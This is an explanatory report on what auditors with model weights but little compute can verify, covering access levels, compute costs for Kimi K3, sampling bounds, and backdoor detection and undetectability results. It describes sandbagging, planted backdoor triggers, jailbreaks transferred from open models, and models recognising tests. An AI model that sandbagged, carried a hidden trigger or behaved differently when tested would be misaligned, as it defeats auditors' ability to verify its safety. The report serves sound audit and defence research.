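# What Auditors with Model Weights but Little Compute Can Verify

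## Access, compute and the kinds of safety claim

An AI audit is a structured examination of whether an AI system meets a stated requirement, usually carried out by people outside the company that built it. An auditor may check a developer's claim that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, that nobody has tampered with it, or that it scores two groups of job applicants alike. How much the auditor can check depends on which parts of the system they may access and how much computing power they can afford. These limits are separate. Anyone with a large disk has been able to download Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, since July 2026, but running it takes a machine that rents for about $75 an hour.

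### The parts of a model

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. The calculation contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or *weights*, most of them in large tables called matrices. To set the weights, the developer trains the model by running text through it, measuring the error in its predictions, and working out how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. The list of these effects, one for each weight, is the *gradient*. Each training step uses it to shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as files. A model whose developer publishes those files is called an open-weight model. The term does not imply that the training data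 or source code is public, as Taboga notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

A *forward pass* is one run of the model over an input. The first layer multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by its weights, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are the *activations*, which, unlike the weights, change from prompt to prompt. To write an answer, the model picks one token based on its output scores, adds it to the input and runs again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes.

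*Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Ordinarily it changes all the weights. A variant that needs less compute freezes the weights and trains a small set of added matrices, called a *LoRA adapter* (LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation).

*Static analysis* means examining the weight files without running the model. The auditor can look for odd patterns in the matrices, or compare them with those of a *reference model*, a trusted earlier or clean version of the same model. An auditor who can run forward passes can record activations and train a *probe* on them, a small classifier that tries to detect some property, such as whether the model is lying. Researchers usually score probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector ranks a random case with the property above a random case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector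 scores 1.0. An auditor who can compute gradients can take them with respect to the input as well as the weights, and so calculate which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer.

Auditors are in roughly three positions. In an *API-only audit*, the auditor can only send inputs to a hosted model and read its outputs through an application programming interface (API). In a *low-compute weight audit*, the auditor holds the weights but has at most a few multi-processor servers for days or weeks. A university group that has downloaded Kimi K3 is in this position, as a small public agency would be if a company gave it a copy of a closed model. In a *full-compute audit*, the auditor has the weights and enough computing power for large test campaigns, extensive retraining or checks of the training run itself. Developers can do all of this with their own models, and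 an outsider might be able to as an *embedded evaluator*, who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff.

### The ranking of access

Most of the argument about what auditors need has been about access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the vocabulary, partly taken from software testing. *Black-box* access lets the auditor send the model inputs of their own design and analyse the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. *White-box* access is unrestricted and includes the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. *Outside-the-box* access covers the developer's work rather than the model, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The paper also describes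 "de facto" white-box access, which is slightly more limited than full white-box access because the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

They then list which techniques each level of access permits. Anyone who can send queries can use test sets and attack the model by hand. Attacks guided by the sampling probabilities require at least grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (working out what the weights compute) require at least de facto white-box access. Checking the training data requires outside-the-box access.

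Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access because there are so many possible inputs that auditors fall back on hunches about which ones matter. Tests built on hunches miss planted behaviour and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to guide their search for failures. The paper points out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box algorithm on an openly published model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models.

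That last example also supports the opposite conclusion, because the attackers had no access to the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2. The paper acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, that nobody has yet scaled thorough mechanistic analysis to large models, and that white-box access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

The ranking barely considers compute. "Computing resources" appears as one label in a diagram of what outside-the-box access might include, and a passing remark recommends attacks on activations to auditors with a limited budget because they need less gradient calculation. Otherwise the ranking assumes that auditors can run any technique they are permitted to use. That was a tolerable simplification for many models of 2024, but permission to fine-tune Kimi K3 is of little use to an auditor who cannot load it into memory. Goyal,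 Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, make the same criticism of the whole debate, and later classifications of access have begun to add further dimensions.

### Six kinds of claim

The ranking also leaves open what the auditor is trying to establish. Developers make at least six kinds of claims, which differ a good deal in how much evidence would settle them.

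The easiest claim to verify is *identity*, meaning that a file is the model the testers examined. A cryptographic hash condenses a file into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one number in the file changes. If the testers recorded the hashes of their files, anyone who has downloaded the model can recompute them on a laptop. A match is close to conclusive evidence of identity, though it doesn't establish which model customers reach through the company's website. A mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering, because a harmless change of file format also changes the hash.

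An *existence* claim states that the model can do a particular thing, such as write working attack code for a known software flaw. One genuine recorded success is enough to prove it. The prompt must not contain the solution, and if the auditor fine-tuned the model first, the examples must not have taught it the skill. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the auditor may have been bad at *elicitation*, the work of bringing out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or training. The model may also be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its real ability on an evaluation.

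*Rate* claims state how often a model does something, for example that it gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1% of cases. To check such a claim, the auditor samples prompts, reads the answers and counts the dangerous ones. An auditor with only API access can do this about as well as one with the weights. Choosing the prompts is harder, because a rate holds only for a particular population of prompts. Usually only the developer knows what real users type, and the rate on questions the auditor invents may be quite different.

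An *absence* claim is a claim that the model has no behaviour or ability of a given kind. The standard example is the claim that a model has no *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that a particular input, the *trigger*, switches on. For example, a coding assistant might write secure programs for everyone except users who mention a certain company name, for whom it inserts a security hole. The claim that a model has no backdoor covers every input the model could receive.

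*Process* claims are about what the developer did in the past, such as a claim that it did not train the model on patients' records. If the model recites a patient's record word for word, that is strong evidence against the claim. Confirming the claim is harder, because training leaves only indirect traces in the weights, and the natural evidence is the training data and logs. Casper and colleagues cite two audits that went through widely used public datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related material that earlier users had overlooked.

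Finally, *system* claims concern the deployed product as a whole, for example that the filters and monitors around the model stop requests for nerve-agent recipes. These safeguards are separate programs and do not come with the weights, so an auditor with a downloaded copy can test only the model's own refusals. An auditor with only API access can attack the real product but, as Casper and colleagues observe, cannot study the filters separately from the model. API access, supposedly the lowest level, is therefore more useful than the weights for checking system claims, which is a reason to be careful with any single ranking of access levels.

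### Why a failed search does not prove absence

The existence claim is that a model shows a behaviour on at least one input, and the absence claim is that it shows the behaviour on none. Each claim is the negation of the other, so a single input that produces the behaviour proves the first and refutes the second. If an auditor tries a thousand inputs and none produces the behaviour, every other input remains untested. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵² different ten-token prompts. Casper and colleagues conclude more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system unless the auditor makes further assumptions about it.

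A failed search is still evidence. Suppose the auditor begins by thinking that there is a probability p of a backdoor, and that the search would find such a backdoor, if there were one, with probability d. After the search comes up empty, the probability of a backdoor is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model has a backdoor (p = 10%), a search that finds nothing lowers it to about 1.1% if the search would catch nine backdoors in ten (d = 90%), but only to 9.1% if it would catch one in ten. Yet both audits might be reported in the same words ("we looked and found no backdoor"). Auditors rarely know d. Researchers estimate it by counting how often a detection method finds the flaw in *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The estimate applies to a real model only to the extent that real flaws resemble planted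 ones.

White-box access gives auditors a second way to support absence claims, which is to argue from the model's internal computation instead of its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. With queries alone, an auditor can collect conversations and look for flattery. With activations, the auditor can test whether a classifier can detect that the user has revealed they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. This is a better argument than a set of transcripts without flattery, but it still relies on a search, because the auditor has tried only some of the possible classifiers, and only on certain conversations.

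### What Kimi K3 costs to hold and run

How much of this a low-compute auditor can attempt depends partly on how much memory and calculation the model requires. Kimi K3 is a good example to work through because its files and dimensions are public. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, of which the model uses 104 billion for any one token. It uses so few because it has a mixture-of-experts design. Every layer but one contains 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, along with two shared experts that are always used. The skipped experts require no calculation, but they have to be in memory because the next token may need them.

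Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, 2.8 trillion weights would take 1.4 terabytes. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, lists the download as 1.56 terabytes in 118 files, most of them weight files of about 17 gigabytes. The download is larger because only the experts are in the 4-bit format, while the other matrices take 16 bits a weight, as NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* deployment page specifies. The 4-bit format also needs some extra space for scaling factors. The download takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second.

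To run the model at normal speed, an auditor has to fit all of this into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, with room for the activations. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, estimates the minimum at 1,680 gigabytes. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors has 2.1 terabytes by NVIDIA's specification, and vLLM's post *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model "barely" fits. The same post gives a minimum of 16 processors for the slightly older B200. Two servers with eight H200s each also work. The cloud company Hyperstack got the model running on 32 H100s, an older chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 processors or more, but that advice is for companies that serve many customers at once, so an auditor can ignore it.

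The auditor therefore needs one B300 server or two of an older kind. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median price of $9.32 an hour for a B300 in November 2026, or about $75 an hour for eight of them and $12,500 for an uninterrupted week. Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 bit on a single 8xB300 pod* quotes $72 an hour for the same machine. A research grant could cover this.

The calculation itself takes little computing time. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter. With 104 billion active parameters, that is 208 billion operations per token, plus some more for attention over long texts. An auditor who wants activations for 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would need to process 10 million tokens, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower of NVIDIA's two ratings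 for the eight-processor server is 108 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, the job takes a little over three minutes.

Writing answers is slower than reading prompts because the processors can work on all of a prompt's tokens at once, but must generate an answer one token at a time and fetch the active weights from memory again for each one. With 16 GB300 processors, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens ahead. Kimi K3 also writes long answers. Taboga cites about 130 million output tokens for one standard suite of benchmarks, twice the median for other models. The suite would take nearly 13 days at 118 tokens a second with one conversation at a time, but running many conversations in parallel shortens this a great deal.

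The same suite cost $2,437 through Moonshot AI's own API, which charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a rented B300 server is cheaper only if it generates about 1,400 tokens a second around the clock. An auditor who only wants to ask the model questions has no financial reason to rent processors, but one who needs to access the activations and gradients or change the weights does have a reason to rent them.

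Exhaustive search is infeasible even when each test takes little compute. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens, and running each through Kimi K3 once, without generating a reply, would take the B300 server about 750 years at its full rated speed.

An auditor with a single processor can also leave the weights on disk and load them a layer at a time. At a reading speed of 5 gigabytes a second, one pass through the whole model takes about five minutes and can process a large batch of prompts. This is workable for recording activations, but generating a 500-token answer requires 500 passes, which take more than forty hours.

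### What fine-tuning costs

Training a model takes far more memory than running it, and ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is beyond a low-compute audit by any reasonable definition. For each weight, fine-tuning stores the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages used by Adam, the usual training algorithm (8 bytes). At 16 bytes a parameter, the total is about 45 terabytes, or the memory of 22 B300 servers with 176 processors, before any allowance for activations. At Sarı's median price, these servers cost about $1,640 an hour, or $275,000 a week, and the auditor also needs people who can make 176 processors work together.

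A LoRA adapter avoids most of the memory needed to train every weight. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, one m by r and the other r by n, whose product is added to the frozen matrix. The rank r is small, often around 16. A 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, the width of Kimi K3, has 51 million entries, while its rank-16 adapter has 229,000, less than half a percent as many. If we simplify by counting four such matrices in the attention part of each of the 93 layers, the whole adapter has 85 million trainable parameters and needs 1.4 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter.

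The frozen model still takes up 1.56 terabytes of memory, which leaves about half a terabyte of working space on one B300 server. Training also has to store activations and backpropagate gradients. One server might be enough for short examples, but two would be safer. Memory use also depends on which matrices get adapters. Rank-16 adapters on every expert would have 26 billion trainable parameters and need about 420 gigabytes, which no longer fits comfortably on one server.

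### Reading the files without running them

Static analysis avoids nearly all of these requirements because it never needs the whole model at once. The files use the safetensors format, which lets a program read a single matrix and leave the rest on disk. Based on the dimensions on the model card, each expert should consist of three 3,584-by-3,072 matrices, each containing about 11 million numbers. One matrix takes up less than 6 megabytes in the 4-bit format and 44 megabytes when the program expands it to full precision. The model has about 247,000 of these matrices. The largest single table, which assigns each token of the vocabulary its starting numbers, needs about 2.3 gigabytes, which an ordinary office computer can hold.

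A common operation in such work is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into a set of directions and the strength of each. It can show whether a late modification has left a few directions unusually strong. Computing the strengths for one expert matrix takes around 10¹¹ operations, so all 247,000 take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶. An ordinary server without a graphics processor, running at a trillion operations a second, would finish in about seven hours. At a tenth of that speed, it would need three days. If the auditor has a reference model of the same design, they can work through the matrices in the same way, loading each matching pair, subtracting one from the other and recording the difference. This requires twice the disk space. Having enough compute to get these results does not mean that they are informative about safety.

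### A 70-billion-parameter model

Many published experiments use much smaller models. Two of the four language models that Goyal and colleagues audited have 70 and 72 billion parameters. A model of this size without experts uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format. The table compares such a model's requirements with those of Kimi K3, using Sarı's median rental prices ($3.92 an hour for an H100).

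| | Kimi K3 | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1.56 TB | 140 GB |
| Operations per token | 208 billion | 140 billion |
| Processors for forward passes | 8 B300s, $75 an hour | 2 H100s, $8 an hour |
| Processors for a small LoRA adapter | 8 to 16 B300s, $75–149 an hour | 4 H100s, $16 an hour |
| Memory for full fine-tuning | 45 TB | 1.1 TB |
| Processors for full fine-tuning | 176 B300s, $1,640 an hour | 16 H100s, $63 an hour |
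| Processors for static analysis | none | none |

Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model but needs only about one and a half times as much computation per token. A method that takes a few thousand forward passes on the smaller model therefore remains feasible on Kimi K3, provided the auditor has a machine that can hold it. A low-compute auditor can also fully fine-tune the smaller model on two rented servers, but doing the same with Kimi K3 requires a full-compute audit.

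These prices are approximate. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a composite price of $2.82 an hour for an H100, well under Sarı's median, because the index is designed to track a moving market price rather than list prices. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or $2 each. An auditor who commits to a longer rental also pays less. The median price for a reserved B300 was $5.02 an hour at the start of November. Finding a B300 may be harder than paying for it, since Sarı could confirm only a tenth of the B300 listings as available.

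## Mathematical limits on what an audit can establish

### What a clean sample proves

An auditor who tries n prompts and sees no failures can put an upper limit on how often the model fails. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of some population of prompts, and the auditor draws n prompts from that population independently. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

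(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the limit 3/n is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty audits with sample size n would find no failures. A single failure in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The table shows how many clean tests an auditor needs for three failure rates, and what those tests cost at Moonshot AI's API prices for Kimi K3, assuming 500 tokens per prompt.

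| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Cost with 500-token answers | Cost with 5,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $2.70 | $23 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $27 | $229 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | $27,000 | $229,000 |

The auditor also has to grade three million answers in the last case, and tests in which the model works through a long task as an agent take far more compute per trial. A failure rate of one in a million matters for a popular product, because a model that answers a billion queries a day would fail a thousand times a day at that rate.

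No number of random prompts brings the limit down to zero, and even three million would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by one particular sequence of three tokens.

### When the test differs from real use

The limit applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the prompts. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in Swahili, and Swahili makes up 0.1% of the test population. A sample of 3,000 prompts has a 5% chance of containing no Swahili, so a sample with no failures is just consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. If 10% of prompts in real use are in Swahili, the model fails on all of them, and its failure rate is a hundred times the limit.

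Small differences in wording can matter as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, with no attempt at trickery. For a question asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's model Phi-4 at about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

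If a model can recognise a test, even an unlimited sample measures only how it behaves under test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests a way round this. The auditor would define an input distribution that gives every input the model might meet in deployment a nonzero probability, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over that distribution. "Catastrophic" would have to be defined so strictly that the model could not produce such an output by accident. The probability would likely be much too small to measure by sampling, which is one reason Wu and Hilton looked for other methods.

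### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

Researchers tested four methods of estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice after a random prompt, such as a string of Python code fragments. The models were transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers. The researchers established the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion prompts of each of eight kinds through each model, and they picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

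Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. The auditor uses gradients to find prompts that make the rare token more likely, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects for this by weighting the results. If a prompt is 1,000 times as common in the altered sample, each hit on it counts as a thousandth of a hit. Another method records the model's final activations on ordinary prompts, without searching for ones that favor the token. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This gives n² artificial activations from n runs, and the share that would produce the rare token is the estimate of its probability.

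Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination overestimated them. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered, and it scored worse than recombination when underestimates were heavily penalized. An auditor who wants a safe upper limit might therefore prefer recombination, since it errs on the high side.

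The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to do without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes their distribution. The networks were simple, 256 units wide with random weights. Using as much computation as 5,695 runs of plain sampling, the algorithm estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%. Its advantage shrank as the networks got deeper. Wu and colleagues have not solved the problem for trained networks, and they expect a solution to require a record of the training process. If so, an auditor with only the finished weights could not use it.

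Angell and colleagues have come closest to a method that a low-compute auditor could use now. They tested five open-weight chat models, ranging in size from Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) to Phi-4 (14 billion). To make harmful answers more common, they added to each model's activations a vector that makes it less likely to refuse. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. On 313 harmful questions, the estimates generally agreed with those from sampling the original model directly, but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

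Here the weights do help with a rate claim, and the same experiments also show why such estimates are needed. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully, but after 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer. The estimates cover only random variation in the answers to a given question, so the auditor still has to choose the right questions. Angell and colleagues could check their figures only against 10,000 plain samples per question, so estimates far below one in 10,000 remain largely unverified.

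### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of prompts to forecast a model's behaviour on a much larger one. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be tiny, and the test may have produced no harmful answers. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so they can use 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 100,000.

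Tests of this method used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, whose sizes are not public, and the versions of both before chat training. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of those about dangerous chemicals and biological agents were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all combinations of sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The longest extrapolations covered nearly three orders of magnitude.

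Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes a single forward pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, which takes much more computation, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. An auditor therefore does not need the weights, although an API that reveals token probabilities greatly reduces the computation required.

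Like the 3/n bound, the method assumes that real prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. It is also unsuited to finding backdoors, because a well-hidden trigger has no effect on prompts that do not contain it. The ten highest scores would therefore look the same with or without the backdoor.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Sampling is very poor at finding backdoors, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that examining the weights cannot always find them either. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have set up the model so that a tiny, secret change to any application gets it approved.

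Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They prove one theorem for auditors who can only query the model and another for auditors who have the weights. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. If unforgeable digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, an adversary can plant a backdoor such that no efficient auditor limited to queries can find even one input on which the model differs from the clean version. The second covers only two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. For these, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be. The adversary can use the agreed data and training algorithm, and tampers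 only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

A limit on efficient auditors leaves open the possibility that an auditor with enormous computing power could succeed. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for one class of deeper networks by showing that the backdoored and honest weights come from almost the same probability distribution. Extra compute therefore barely helps an auditor who examines only the finished weights of these networks. For example, if the distance between the two distributions is 0.01, an auditor with unlimited compute who sees one model, equally likely to be backdoored or honest, will guess correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

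The result assumes that the network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is also narrower than the one in the bank example. Its owner can take any input and find a different one that the network treats as nearly identical, but cannot choose an arbitrary output. Nobody else can find such inputs efficiently.

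Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, if only because training adjusts their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier result by other researchers that does extend to some language models, but it uses cryptographic tools that are far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. So the theorems about weights do not show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a model like Kimi K3. They do rule out a detector that works on every network, and therefore a general argument that an auditor with the weights and enough compute must eventually find whatever is there.

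Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that all of these theorems assume the adversary constructs the weights. This assumption fits an audit in which the developer is under suspicion, but not an attack by an outsider who only slips bad examples into the training data.

An undetectable backdoor can sometimes still be removed. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise some backdoors, if the defender knows roughly how large the secret input changes that trigger them are. An auditor could also verify the training run, including the source of its random numbers, but this requires the developer's cooperation. Further training is less dependable, because some of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors provably survive it.

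### Backdoors that a defender can learn

Other results are more favourable to the defender, but they concern a different task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker may alter the model in any way that changes its answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The trigger is random, because hiding the backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it.

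With unlimited compute, the defender's best chance of success depends on ε and on the *VC dimension* of the class of models. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. In the proof, the defender learns from random examples what the original model would have answered, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the model's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

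Christiano and colleagues also show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the much broader class of all reasonably small circuits. Even the positive result is of limited use to a low-compute auditor, because relearning a large language model several times would take far more compute than the audit, and the defender can examine a trigger only after someone has come across it.

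*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only poison the training data, by attaching a bad response to examples that satisfy a secret rule. If training on these examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the secret rule from them. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule with the same error rate. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor this way.

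Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples labelled as triggers and non-triggers. An investigator may have them after an attack is discovered, but an auditor who does not know whether there is a backdoor usually has none. Kaneko claims only to reconstruct the rule, not to detect that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, so it does not contradict the undetectability theorems. It suggests that detection is more promising for poisoned fine-tuning, and Khilar presents a working detector as an instance of Kaneko's claim.

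### Having the developer do most of the evaluations

Many rate claims are about common events, such as a model answering 80% of medical questions correctly. To check such a claim to within a margin g, an auditor working alone has to grade on the order of 1/g² answers, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For a margin of one percentage point (g = 0.01), that is about 10,000. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the developer can do this work without the auditor having to trust its results. The auditor then needs only on the order of 1/g evaluations, or about 100. Strictly, g is the gap between the error the auditor will accept in a claim and the error they want to be sure of catching.

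In the simplest version, the two sides agree on 10,000 random questions. The developer runs the model on all of them, grades the answers and gives the auditor the full list of marks. The auditor confirms that the marks average 80%, then picks some questions at random and evaluates the model on them independently. If the model's true score on the 10,000 questions is 79%, at least 100 of the marks must be false. Each check has at least a 1% chance of hitting one, so by the 3/n bound, the "order of 100" checks becomes about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a false mark. A complete protocol also has to allow for sampling error in the 10,000 questions.

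Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. The saving is much smaller for claims that a failure almost never happens, because an auditor working alone needs only about 300 tests without a failure to tell a failure rate of zero from one of 1%.

How much work the auditor saves also depends on where the questions come from. If they come from real users, the auditor still has to collect about 10,000 fresh ones, even though the model is evaluated on only a few hundred. If a public program generates the questions from a random seed, the auditor needs to generate only the ones they check. Many auditors can then reuse the developer's work, if the seed comes from something like a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model. But the result holds only for the generated questions, and the auditor has to trust that these resemble real use.

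The auditor must also be sure that the developer does not change the model after learning the questions. An auditor with the weights can record their hashes beforehand and run the checks on their own copy. In an API-only audit, the auditor has to trust that the developer is serving the same model throughout.

Finally, the auditor and developer must grade answers in nearly the same way. If their grades differ by κ on average, the usable margin falls from g to g − 2κ. With g = 0.01, the method fails once average disagreement reaches half a percentage point, which is a strict standard for human judgements of whether an answer is harmful. At κ = 0.004 the method still works, but the margin is only 0.002, which increases the number of evaluations needed to the order of 2,500 for the auditor and 250,000 for the developer.

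## Experiments that read weights without running the model

Static analysis is most reliable for identifying where a model file came from and which parts of it someone has changed. Researchers have also used it to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models. This works well on some small models, but the evidence for larger ones is limited, and some of it is discouraging.

### Hashes, differences and descent

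An auditor who has two versions of a model can find which weights changed by subtracting one version from the other, matrix by matrix. Any matrix whose difference is exactly zero is unchanged. Comparing file hashes would show only that the files differ. Subtraction can check a claim that an update altered only the attention matrices, for example, because a single changed number anywhere else refutes it.

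If one copy is in a different number format, nearly every weight differs slightly, and the auditor has to judge how similar the two copies are. A common measure is the cosine between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, found a cosine of 0.998 between the open-weight model Mistral-7B and a copy compressed to about 4 bits a weight. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The cosine therefore makes it easy to tell a compressed copy from a different model, but not from a lightly altered copy. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, has a cosine of 0.9998 with its parent, which is higher than the compressed copy's cosine with Mistral-7B. An auditor who knows the exact compression procedure can often avoid this problem by applying it to the original and comparing hashes.

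Auditors may also want to know whether one model descends from another, either to check a developer's claim that it trained its model from scratch or to find a clean ancestor to compare with a suspect model. Documentation often omits this information. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face named no parent. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the attention weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

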